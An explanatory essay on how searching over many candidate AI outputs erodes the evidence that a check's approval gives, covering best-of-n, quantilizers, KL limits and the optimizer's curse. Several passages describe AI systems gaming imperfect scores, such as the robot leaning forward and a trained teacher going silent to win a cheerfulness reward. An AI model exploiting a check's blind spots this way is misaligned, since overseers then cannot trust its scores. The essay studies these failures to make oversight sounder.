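# How searching over many candidate outputs affects confidence that the chosen AI output is safe

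## What it means to search over candidates, and how the search is measured

A language model can produce many slightly different answers to the same request, and a person or program can then keep the one that looks best. Developers select prompts, agents and trained models in the same way. This often improves results, but it also changes how much evidence a good score provides, because the output was selected partly for that score.

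Suppose a coding assistant writes 1,024 versions of a program. A second AI model scores each version out of 100, sometimes wrongly, and the team ships the version with the highest score, a 97. How much should that score reassure the team, compared with a 97 on the only version the assistant wrote?

Each version is a *candidate*, and *n* is the number of candidates searched, here 1,024. The reviewer is the *check*, a term for any imperfect test, filter, judge or score. A mark of 80 or more counts as a pass. In this invented example, 1% of the versions the assistant writes have a security hole, which is the *base rate* of unsafe candidates. The reviewer passes 5% of the versions with a hole, which is its *false acceptance rate*, and 90% of the sound ones. If the assistant writes a single version and the reviewer passes it, the chance that it has a hole is about 1 in 1,800. But among 1,024 versions,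 roughly ten have holes, and the chance that the reviewer passes at least one of them is about 40%.

The team would need a *trusted measure* to find the risk in the shipped program, because neither number gives it. A trusted measure is a better test that played no part in the choice, such as a slow audit by security specialists. If the audit gives the winner 85 on the same scale, the score that decided the choice was 12 points higher, and this gap is the *inflation*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use the word in this sense for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. They take the score that decided the choice and subtract accuracy on *held-out data*, which are test items that nobody used to generate or choose candidates. Luck helps a candidate win, so a winner's inflation tends to be positive even when the check is right on average.

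The number of candidates, n, affects how confident the team should be in the chosen output, even though the shipped code is the same whatever else the assistant wrote. The team knows the code mainly through its mark, and the top mark among 1,024 candidates is different evidence from a mark on a single try. A larger n need not lower confidence, because each extra candidate is a chance of a good program as well as a chance of error. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Brown and colleagues in which the share of problems with at least one correct sample grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. According to the survey, those correct samples turn into correct final answers only if the candidates are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

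### Three ways of choosing

A lot depends on the rule for picking the winner. The simplest is to keep the first candidate that passes. Programmers who use language models often work like this, as Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe: they generate programs until one gets through the task's tests. If the candidates are independent draws, the one they keep is a random draw from everything that would pass. In the example its risk stays at 1 in 1,800 whether the pass comes on the first try or the fifth. (A very long run of failures is another matter, since it suggests that the assumed rates were wrong.)

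The team in the example instead kept the version with the highest score. Drawing n candidates independently and keeping the top one is called *best-of-n*. With the same 5% false acceptance rate, the risk now depends on how the reviewer scores the few unsafe versions that it wrongly passes. If those versions score in the low 80s, a sound version will almost always beat them, and the search makes the shipped program safer than a single draw would. If the flaw comes with a feature that the reviewer scores very highly, an unsafe version wins whenever one gets through, and the risk is the full 40%.

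Many deployed systems combine the two rules, filtering first and then ranking the remaining candidates by a different score, such as predicted user satisfaction. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, built a toy model of this in which 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The unsafe 1% are worse on average, but the ranking score's errors are five times as wide on them as on the safe ones, so it occasionally rates one far too high. Excluding cases where nothing passed, the output was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. When the system instead picked at random among the candidates that passed, the rate stayed near 2.3% regardless of the number of candidates. The filter let through the same proportion of unsafe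 candidates in both versions, so the ranking caused the increase. The error widths were chosen to show the effect, so the model proves that it can happen but provides little evidence of how often it does.

### Bits of selection

Raw counts are an awkward way to compare searches, because the hundredth extra candidate matters much less than the second. The usual unit is the *bit of selection*. Choosing one candidate out of n is log₂ n bits, so choosing one of two is 1 bit and choosing one of 1,024 is 10 bits. Writing another 1,024 programs would add only one bit. Choosing from the top fraction q of candidates is log₂(1/q) bits, so picking at random from the best-scoring 1% would have given the team 6.6 bits. Keeping the first version to pass a reviewer who passes 89% of everything is about a sixth of a bit. That figure depends on how strict the reviewer is, so it stays the same however many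 versions the assistant wrote.

The idea comes from Yudkowsky (2008), who proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* a way to measure how strongly any process, such as a mind or natural selection, pushes the world toward outcomes it favours. He ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. For example, the second-best of eight outcomes is in the top quarter, so it scores 2 bits (*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, 2023). Each further bit halves the share, so the median outcome scores 1 bit and the 75th percentile scores 2 (Altair, 2023, *Draft: Introduction to Optimization*).

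Altair points out that this measure depends on the probability distribution one starts from, and that for a person steering their life it is hard to say what the "unoptimised" distribution would be. Search over AI outputs mostly avoids this problem. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes processes that try many options and output one of them from processes that get a single path through the world, such as a guided missile. Search over AI outputs is the first kind, so the chosen output can be compared fairly objectively with a randomly chosen option. In the example, that option is one more version from the same assistant with the same prompt.

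A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure does not include the number of trials. Yudkowsky measured the rarity of the result, whereas log₂ n measures the effort spent searching. For best-of-n with distinct, independent candidates, the two nearly agree, because the best of 1,024 usually falls around the top thousandth. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that, if no two candidates tie, the winner outscores a fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99.9% for n = 1,024.

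However, "outscores" refers only to the reviewer's ranking, so the ten bits measure selection by the reviewer's scores. If those scores were unrelated to security, ten bits of selection would leave the risk at exactly the 1% base rate.

Technical papers often report a slightly smaller number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Take a candidate whose score is at percentile u, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies its probability of being the output by n·uⁿ⁻¹. For n = 1,024, this factor reaches its maximum of 1,024, or ten bits, at the very top, and the bound on risk relies on that maximum. The factor is about 370 at the 99.9th percentile and about 1/29 at the 99th, so the search makes a candidate at the 99th percentile less likely to be the output. The divergence is the average of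 the factor's logarithm over the outputs that win. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n in natural logarithms, which converts to 8.6 bits for n = 1,024.

### Independent and adaptive search

So far the assistant has written each version without regard to how earlier ones scored, which is an *independent search*. In an *adaptive search*, it reads the reviewer's comments on each version and writes the next one to address them. By version 40, the reviewer's comments, including the mistaken ones, have shaped the code 39 times.

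In the systems that Hu and Tang study, a model receives its current instruction and four of its failures each round, then produces four rewrites of the instruction. The loop scores the rewrites on a small set of test items and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The next round starts from there, usually with the same test items.

Counting candidates understates how much selection such a loop can apply. Ten rounds of four make 40 candidates, and an independent search over 40 would apply 5.3 bits of selection. But if the loop always builds on the best of the four, the scores select one path among 4¹⁰, or about a million, which is 20 bits. This is a ceiling, reached only if each round's selection carries over in full to the next, and real rewrites lose some of what earlier rounds gained. Demski makes the same point in general terms, arguing that a filter that accepts or rejects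 things is a weak optimiser because it selects only once, whereas natural selection is a strong one because it repeats.

There is correspondingly less theory about adaptive search. Wachi and colleagues' results require independent draws and explicitly exclude tree search and self-refinement. The researchers suspect that adaptive methods could amplify a safety filter's errors more strongly, but they have not shown this.

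### When n is the wrong number

Even for independent search, n can be misleading, most obviously when candidates repeat. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in which a model has two equally likely outputs and the check prefers one of them. For 1,024 draws, the formula above gives 8.6 bits. But the search can at most raise the preferred output's probability from one half to one, which is one bit, however large n is. They prove that the formula gives an upper limit, which is close to the true value when each possible output is so improbable that the same one rarely comes up twice.

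Long outputs from a language model usually meet that condition if "the same" means identical character for character. This provides little reassurance, because two programs that differ only in their variable names count as different but have the same security holes.

Near-copies are very common. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) reports a test in which a language model listed possible criticisms of ten research papers, 512 for each. Of the 5,120 candidates, only 656 were distinct in meaning. Le Bronnec and colleagues looked for near-copies among sampled programs with JPlag, a student plagiarism detector that can match programs even when variables have been renamed. They found that training a model purely for correct code made its samples more alike in 57% of comparisons and less alike in 36%. Asking a model for changes does not reliably prevent repetition. In *Mutation Without Variation*,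 Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models alter a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. A conventional mutation method, which swaps in random pieces of code, produced no comparable repetition.

The effect of duplicate candidates on the risk depends on the kind of error the check makes. Suppose the 1,024 versions are ten programs with cosmetic differences. If the reviewer always gives the same program the same mark, an unsafe program has ten chances to pass rather than 1,024, and the search is worth about 3.3 bits. If the reviewer's marks vary from one reading to the next, every copy is another chance to pass, and the top mark is inflated almost as much as if all 1,024 were different. Real checks make both kinds of error. Hu and Tang split the error in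 a candidate's measured gain into a part shared by all the candidates in a round and a part specific to each candidate. Only the second part lets one candidate beat another by luck, and it made up 44 to 60% of the error variance in their runs.

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives a practical way to count distinct candidate programs. It runs every candidate on the same inputs and groups those that give identical results, including error types. The number of groups is a better guide than n to how many distinct candidates there are, at least for ordinary behaviour. For safety, the count can be too low, because two programs may agree on every tested input while one has a back door triggered by an untested input.

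Although copies usually make n too large, undisclosed attempts make it too small. Suppose the assistant drafts 32 versions of a program for each request without saying so, and shows only the best. A developer makes the request 32 times and gives the customer the best result. The developer has seen 32 programs and the customer sees one, but if the same reviewer did the scoring at both stages, the search covered 1,024.

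A workable test is that a discarded attempt counts toward n if the team would have shipped it had it scored higher. Drafts that the reviewer scored lower than the chosen one count, including any the developer has forgotten. Runs that crashed before they were scored don't count, nor do versions of a different program. Attempts scored by an earlier reviewer are less clear, and they count to the extent that the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Changing the check can also be a form of search. If a team tries five wordings of the reviewer's instructions before the reviewer approves, a bad program has had five chances to pass.

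A customer told only that an output scored 97 cannot tell whether it was the first attempt or the best of a thousand. To interpret the score, the customer also needs either a truthful count of the candidates (n) or a result from a trusted measure that was not used to choose the output.

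## Theory: how much a search can raise the chance of an unsafe output

Anyone who knows the number of candidates, n, and the base rate of unsafe outputs can put an upper limit on the chance that the chosen output is unsafe, however good or bad the check is.

Let p be the base rate of unsafe outputs. Each draw is safe with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The search can output something unsafe only if at least one candidate is unsafe, so:

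risk of the chosen output ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

The second limit, np, is the sum of the n chances. It is slightly too high because it counts a search twice if two of its candidates are unsafe.

Each bit of selection, meaning each doubling of the number of candidates, can at most double the risk that the chosen output is unsafe. The best of 2n candidates is always the best of one of two groups of n, so its risk is at most the sum of the two group winners' risks, which is twice the risk for the best of n.

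Suppose that p is 1 in 10,000. Four bits of selection, or 16 candidates, give a risk of at most 0.16%. Ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, give at most 9.7% (the simpler bound np gives 10.2%). Fourteen bits, or 16,384 candidates, give at most 81%, and np is useless here because it exceeds 100%.

The first formula requires independent draws, but np holds even for near-copies, as long as each candidate taken alone is unsafe with probability p. If a safety filter runs first, as in Wachi and colleagues' toy model, p is the unsafe share of the candidates that pass the filter.

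A limit on the risk is harder to set for adaptive search, because later candidates no longer come from the original distribution. If a loop picks one of four rewrites in each of ten rounds, p must be the chance of an unsafe output after ten rewrites made without selection, and n must be the number of possible paths, about a million. The limit is still valid, but it is only useful if p is well below one in a million.

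### When search raises the risk and when it lowers it

The risk reaches the ceiling if the check scores every unsafe output above every safe one. This could happen if the check favors fast programs and those that skip a security step are the fastest. If the check instead scores every unsafe output below every safe one, the search chooses an unsafe output only when all n candidates are unsafe, which has probability pⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, searching over two candidates lowers the risk to 1 in 100 million. In Beirami and colleagues' example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the lower-scoring one is chosen with probability 1/2ⁿ.

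Most checks are somewhere in between, and the risk then depends on how common unsafe outputs are near the top of the ranking. If p is still 1 in 10,000 and all the unsafe outputs are spread evenly over the top 1% of scores, they make up 1% of that group. The best of 1,024 candidates almost always comes from the group, so its risk is about 1%. That is 100 times the base rate, well below the limit of 1,024 times, and further searching would not raise it. The dangerous case is a check that occasionally overrates an unsafe output enormously (statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed), because the unsafe share then keeps growing toward the very top.

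### How well anyone knows the base rate

The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of p, and a single draw per request is a poor way to estimate a small probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several language models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, all but one of the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, the number of requests that produced at least one harmful answer was 6 to 60 times as large. A Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than a Qwen model, but their order reversed after 1,000 answers per request.

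Those counts correspond to the worst possible check, which picks a harmful answer whenever one exists. We can infer little from them about what an ordinary check would choose, but they show that p can be well above zero for requests that look safe on one try.

Risk also varies between requests. The limit based on the average p still holds, but it can be far above the actual risk. For example, if one request in 10,000 always gets an unsafe answer and the others never do, the risk stays at one in 10,000 however many candidates are searched.

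If a team inspects m independent draws with a trusted measure and finds nothing unsafe, it can be 95% confident that p, the chance that a single draw is unsafe, is below about 3/m. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% for the output chosen from 1,024 draws requires p to be about 1 in 100,000 or lower. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 inspections that find nothing unsafe. Auditing only the chosen output usually takes much less work.

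### Choosing at random from the top

Best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring output, so it favours the outputs that a check overrates most. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder rule that she called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution, meaning the outputs a system would produce without selection and how often it would produce each. It ranks these outputs by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises her work, the expected harm from a choice in the top 10% is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and from a choice in the top 1% at most 100 times.

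Choosing from the top fraction q makes each output in it 1/q times as likely as before and all others impossible. The expected harm is the sum of each output's harm times its probability. No term in that sum grows by more than a factor of 1/q, so the total doesn't either. Harm can't be negative but can otherwise be any size, so the guarantee covers severity as well as frequency. If every unsafe output has a harm of 1 and every safe one has a harm of 0, the expected harm is the probability of an unsafe output, and the limit is p/q. For a base rate p of 1 in 10,000 and a q of 1%, that limit is 1%.

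A search can also keep the first candidate whose score passes a fixed threshold. If the threshold admits the top fraction q of candidates, this multiplies the chance of an unsafe output by at most 1/q. Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen candidate outscores a fresh draw with probability 1 − q/2. To match the best of 1,024 on this measure, the threshold has to admit about the top 1 in 512. The risk can then rise at most 512-fold instead of 1,024-fold, and the search takes 512 draws on average instead of 1,024. However, this method requires knowing in advance which score marks the top 1 in 512.

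Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher scores. If a rule made some output more than 1/q times as likely as before, and all the cost were in that output, the expected cost would rise by a factor of more than 1/q. A rule that keeps the guarantee wherever the cost may be can therefore multiply each output's probability by at most 1/q. It gets the highest scores by multiplying the probabilities of the top outputs by the full 1/q.

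Adding a bonus for ordinary-looking outputs to the score is not a substitute for quantilization. Ryan Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that a system that maximises such a mixed score still tends to settle on one output. If that output had a base probability of one in a billion, always choosing it makes it a billion times as likely.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse another mild rule, soft best-of-n. It draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(β × score), so higher-scoring candidates are more likely to be chosen. If scores run from 0 to 1, no output becomes more than n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β)) times as likely as in a single draw. For 1,024 candidates and β = 3, that limit is about 20 times.

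Randomising the choice can help greatly when the check's few large errors are among the highest scores. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent that looks for a rewarding state to stay in, where up to 0.1% of states display a false reward. An agent that always goes to the highest displayed reward can end up with almost no true reward. One that picks at random among states displaying at least 0.97 out of 1 falls short of the best possible result by at most about 0.06. This bound assumes that at least 3% of all states are truly worth 0.97 or more. False states then make up at most about 3% of the pool the agent picks from, which is the p/q limit again. Everitt and colleagues add that randomising would achieve nothing if the errors fell on states at random.

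### Objections to relying on the base distribution

A quantilizer's limit on the chance of an unsafe output is a multiple of the base distribution's risk. If 1 in 20 unselected outputs is unsafe, the limit for a choice from the top 1% is 100 times 5%, or 500%, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 100%. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on how the designers specify the base distribution.

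The guarantee is also weakest where search is most useful. If only one program in a million solves a task, finding it takes about 20 bits of selection, which raises the upper bound on the risk by a factor of a million. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where ordinary outputs are nearly good enough.

A third problem is that an acceptable average can hide large harms offset by equally large benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden effect of +100 and the other half have one of −100. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but the top half by score could consist entirely of harmful actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the base distribution without any selection has a guarantee. This problem matters when a team combines benefits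 and harms in a single number. It doesn't affect the p/q limit on the probability of an unsafe output, because a safe output can't cancel an unsafe one.

The increases in risk from separate searches can multiply. Suppose an assistant writes two modules of a program, and a team picks each at random from the top eighth of its candidates. Each module's risk rises at most 8-fold, but if the harm requires a particular pair of modules, the probability of that pair can rise 64-fold. If the team instead picked from the top eighth of complete programs, the probability could rise at most 8-fold. With ten modules, the limit is still 8-fold when picking complete programs, but about a billion-fold when picking each module separately.

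Carey's experiments suggest that quantilizers can work well without a theoretical guarantee, and that a guarantee doesn't ensure good results. He used three simple video games in which the score given to the system differed from the real goal. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned forward. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human games, and in all three tasks they did better on the real goal than a system trained to maximise the score. Compared with plain imitation of all the human games, imitating the top 1% did much better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including the only one where the theory gave a guarantee. The theory assumes exact access to the base distribution, whereas Carey's systems had to learn it from a limited number of recorded games.

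### Kullback–Leibler divergence as a limit

Training a model to score well involves no obvious n, so developers often limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model instead. As with best-of-n, this divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability changes. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound on the divergence between best-of-n and the original model. If a model has L equally likely outputs, the divergence stops growing once n is around L, while the formula keeps rising. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", which has few plausible answers, the formula was already too high at about 20 candidates. Many papers treated the formula as exact and therefore overstated how far best-of-n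 moves a model from its starting point.

A limit on KL divergence gives surprisingly weak protection against rare events. Suppose training raises the probability of an unsafe output from p to P and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged. No way of reaching P has a lower KL divergence than this one, which costs:

P · ln(P/p) + (1 − P) · ln((1 − P)/(1 − p))

If p is one in a million and P is 9.5%, the unsafe output becomes 95,000 times as likely. The logarithm of 95,000 is only about 11.5, and multiplying it by 9.5% gives 1.09 nats. The other outputs become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.09 and leaves a total of 1 nat. A budget of 1 nat is therefore enough to raise a one-in-a-million chance to 9.5%. If the initial chance were one in a trillion, the same budget could still raise it to 4.3%.

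Best-of-6 has a KL divergence of at most 0.96 nats, almost the same, yet it can raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most six in a million, because it can't make any output more than six times as likely. A limit on KL divergence alone allows a very large increase for a few outputs if the probabilities of the rest barely change.

A second weakness appears when the original model is an imitation of people whom the developers trust. Suppose those people never take some action, the imitation takes it 0.1% of the time, and training leaves the imitation unchanged. The trained model then has zero KL divergence from the imitation but infinite KL divergence from the people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a serious problem, because a careful imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour in situations it has never seen. They study an idealised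 imitator that weighs all computable hypotheses and favours simple ones. They prove that once a simple but unprecedented event has occurred, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward with a small KL divergence from the imitator, however safely the people behaved. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an AI teacher to get cheerful replies from a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the teacher's starting point. An empty reply counted as neutral. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say almost nothing, which made the student go silent too. A separate AI judge preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons, and in 85% when the budget was 10 nats. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000,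 and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had such a silent teacher.

The first few silences used most of the allowed KL divergence. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The paper therefore recommends limiting the total KL divergence of a conversation rather than the average per word.

The experiment shows that a fairly tight KL budget can permit behaviour that the original model would almost never produce. However, a silent teacher is a mild failure, and the experiment did not test the claim that high-reward behaviour tends to be simple. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible model of the people being imitated, and asks for help when the models disagree. In theory this solves the problem of imperfect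 imitation, but they had no practical way to build it.

### A tighter limit from chi-squared divergence

Let w be the factor by which a search multiplies an output's probability. Over the base distribution, w has mean 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence, χ². Aminian and colleagues use this divergence, which gives more weight to large values of w, to measure how well a base model covers high-scoring answers.

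Now assign each output a 1 if it is unsafe and a 0 if it is safe. The rise in risk caused by the search is the covariance between this number and w over the base distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. These are √χ² for w and √(p(1 − p)) for the safety number, so:

risk of the chosen output ≤ p + √(χ² · p(1 − p))

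When χ² is 1, a one-in-a-million risk can rise to about one in a thousand, and a one-in-a-trillion risk can rise to about one in a million. For best-of-n, χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). This limit is about 2.3 for 6 candidates and about 511 for 1,024.

The table compares the upper limits that each measure gives on its own. Best-of-n can multiply the chance of an unsafe output by at most n, and a random choice from the top fraction q can multiply it by at most 1/q.

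| Search | Base rate | Ceiling from the largest factor | Ceiling from chi-squared | Ceiling from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0006% | 0.15% | 9.2% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 57% |
| Best of 1,024 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.2% | 23% | 71% |

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two searches. Suppose one search picks the best of 1,024 candidates and another picks the first candidate that scores in the top 1 in 512. Their picks are equally likely to outscore a fresh draw. The best-of-1,024 search has the lower KL divergence, at 8.6 bits against 9.0. But the largest factor by which it can multiply an output's probability is twice as high, so the ceiling on the risk of a rare unsafe output is also about twice as high.

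For best-of-n and quantilizers, the design determines the largest factor by which the search can raise an output's probability, so there is no reason to use the weaker limits. For a trained model, this factor is usually unknown, and developers have to estimate an average, such as the KL divergence, from sampled outputs. Those estimates can easily miss unsafe outputs. Suppose training raises the probability of an unsafe output from one in a million to one in a thousand. A sample of 500 outputs from the trained model will probably not contain it, and it adds only about 0.007 nats to the KL divergence.

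## Theory: how far the winning score overstates the winner

The limits above concern whether the chosen output is unsafe. Teams also use the winning score to estimate how good the output is, and luck inflates that estimate even when the check is right on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this problem in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and a manager takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation, or *spread* for short, is the typical distance from the average.) Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because choosing the highest favors estimates that are too high. On average, the manager therefore expects 0.85 from an option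 worth zero.

Real differences between the options weaken the effect. If the true values lie one spread apart, the best option wins 73% of the time and the average overstatement falls to 0.54. At three spreads apart, it wins 98% of the time and the overstatement is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error that had made the original figures much too low, for example 0.22 instead of 0.54.

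A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that choosing the option with the highest estimate may well be the best decision available, and that the only error is expecting the option to be as good as its estimate.

### The normal case

Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves. Quality has spread s and error has spread e. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the score has variance s² + e². For normal curves, the expected quality rises in a straight line with the score, and the slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is s², because the error has nothing to do with quality. This gives:

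expected true advantage = measured advantage × s²/(s² + e²)

"Advantage" here means distance above the average candidate. Hu and Tang note that the formula matches the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

The winner's measured advantage is the score's spread, √(s² + e²), times the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal curve. The last two columns of the table assume that quality and error each have a spread of 1.

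| Candidates (n) | Bits of selection | Average maximum of n standard normals | Winner's measured advantage | Winner's true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

For 100 candidates, the measured advantage is 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Half of it is real, and the other half, 1.77, is inflation. If draft answers are worth 50 points on average and both spreads are 10 points, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts will score about 85 and be worth about 68.

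Searching over more candidates helps, but with diminishing returns, because the maximum score grows roughly like √(2 ln n). Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.52 to the true advantage, and it adds the same amount to the inflation. With a worse check, most of the apparent gain is error. If the error's spread is three times that of quality, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a measured advantage of 7.93 and a true advantage of 0.79.

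Scores can be inflated even when there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a loop that accepts a rewrite only if it scores better than the current version. If the rewrite is truly worse by one error spread, the average error when the loop accepts it is 1.53 spreads. An accepted rewrite therefore looks about half a spread better on average, although it is a full spread worse.

### Shrinking the scores

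To correct for this, Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as uncertain evidence and using Bayes' rule to combine it with what was known beforehand. In the normal case, this moves every score toward the average by the factor above. The winner's 3.55 becomes 1.77, which is correct on average.

This calculation does not use the number of candidates. If the candidates are independent, the other scores give no information about the error in the winner's score, so a given score needs the same correction whether it belongs to the only candidate or to the best of a thousand. But this holds only for someone who already knows the average quality and both spreads. A customer who sees only the winning score still needs to know how many candidates there were.

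Both spreads can be hard to estimate. The scores alone reveal only the total variance, s² + e². Scoring the same candidate several times shows how much the check's results vary, but misses any mistake the check makes every time. Suppose half of the error variance in the equal-spread example comes from such repeated mistakes. A team that relied on rescoring would then use a factor of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and would estimate the true advantage of the best of 100 as 2.66 instead of 1.77. It is safer to audit a random sample of candidates with a trusted measure and see how steeply audited quality rises with the score.

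Shrinking the estimates doesn't change their ranking if the check is equally accurate for every candidate, but it can change the winner if the check is more accurate for some than for others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of Smith and Winkler's work, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled with its exact count, 50. The labels on the other nine have large random errors, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 was the best choice.

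Another commenter reasonably objects that the corrected estimates still rest on prior guesses and may just hide old mistakes. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on Meta's online experiments, agree in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. Their method adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce that sensitivity. Selection also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) address this in *Inference on Winners* with intervals designed for winners.

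### Light and heavy tails

In the normal case, the same share of the measured advantage is real at every score. With other error distributions, this share can drop sharply at high scores. Whether it does depends on the distribution's *tail*, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an error, and quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If errors have the same distribution, a candidate that scores at least 10 above average most likely has a quality of about 5 and an error of about 5, because one deviation of 10 is far rarer than two of 5 together. If errors instead have a heavy tail, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x, an error above 10 has a chance of 1 in 1,000, while a quality above 5 has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. Almost every candidate with such a score then has ordinary quality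 and a huge error, and the average quality is only about 0.3. Among candidates that score at least 100, it is about 0.03. In this range, a higher score is a sign of lower quality, a reversal that *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives for power-law errors with a thicker tail than quality.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both outcomes. They consider an output picked at random from those that score above a threshold, and let the threshold rise without limit.

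- If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the pick falls back to the overall average. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.
- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential curve and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality grows without limit.

Both theorems assume that the error is independent of quality.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out the same question for best-of-n when quality has a maximum. As n grows, the winner's expected quality approaches that maximum if the errors are normal, levels off between the average and the maximum if they have an exponential tail, and eventually returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

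Quality may not start to fall until the number of candidates is very large. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality rose and then fell for the heaviest-tailed errors they tried. For errors with a tail only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's, quality was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. They also prove that if a fault in the check is confined to the top fraction δ of scores, it can change the winner's expected quality by at most nδ times the range of possible quality, where n is the number of candidates. A fault in the top 1 in 10,000 scores therefore has almost no effect in a test with 100 candidates but can dominate a search over 100,000.

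This matters for trained models too, because training can push much further into the tail than best-of-n usually does. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, training could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence.

### Heavy tails and limits on KL divergence

A KL limit protects only weakly against rare events, and even less when scores have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores of the original model's outputs have a heavy tail, another model can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily close to zero. This result does not assume independence.

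Suppose again that the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. Raising the total probability of outputs scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original model. Raising the probability of scores above 100,000 to 0.01% also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.002 nats. In that second model, 99.99% of the outputs are the same as before, so true quality has hardly changed.

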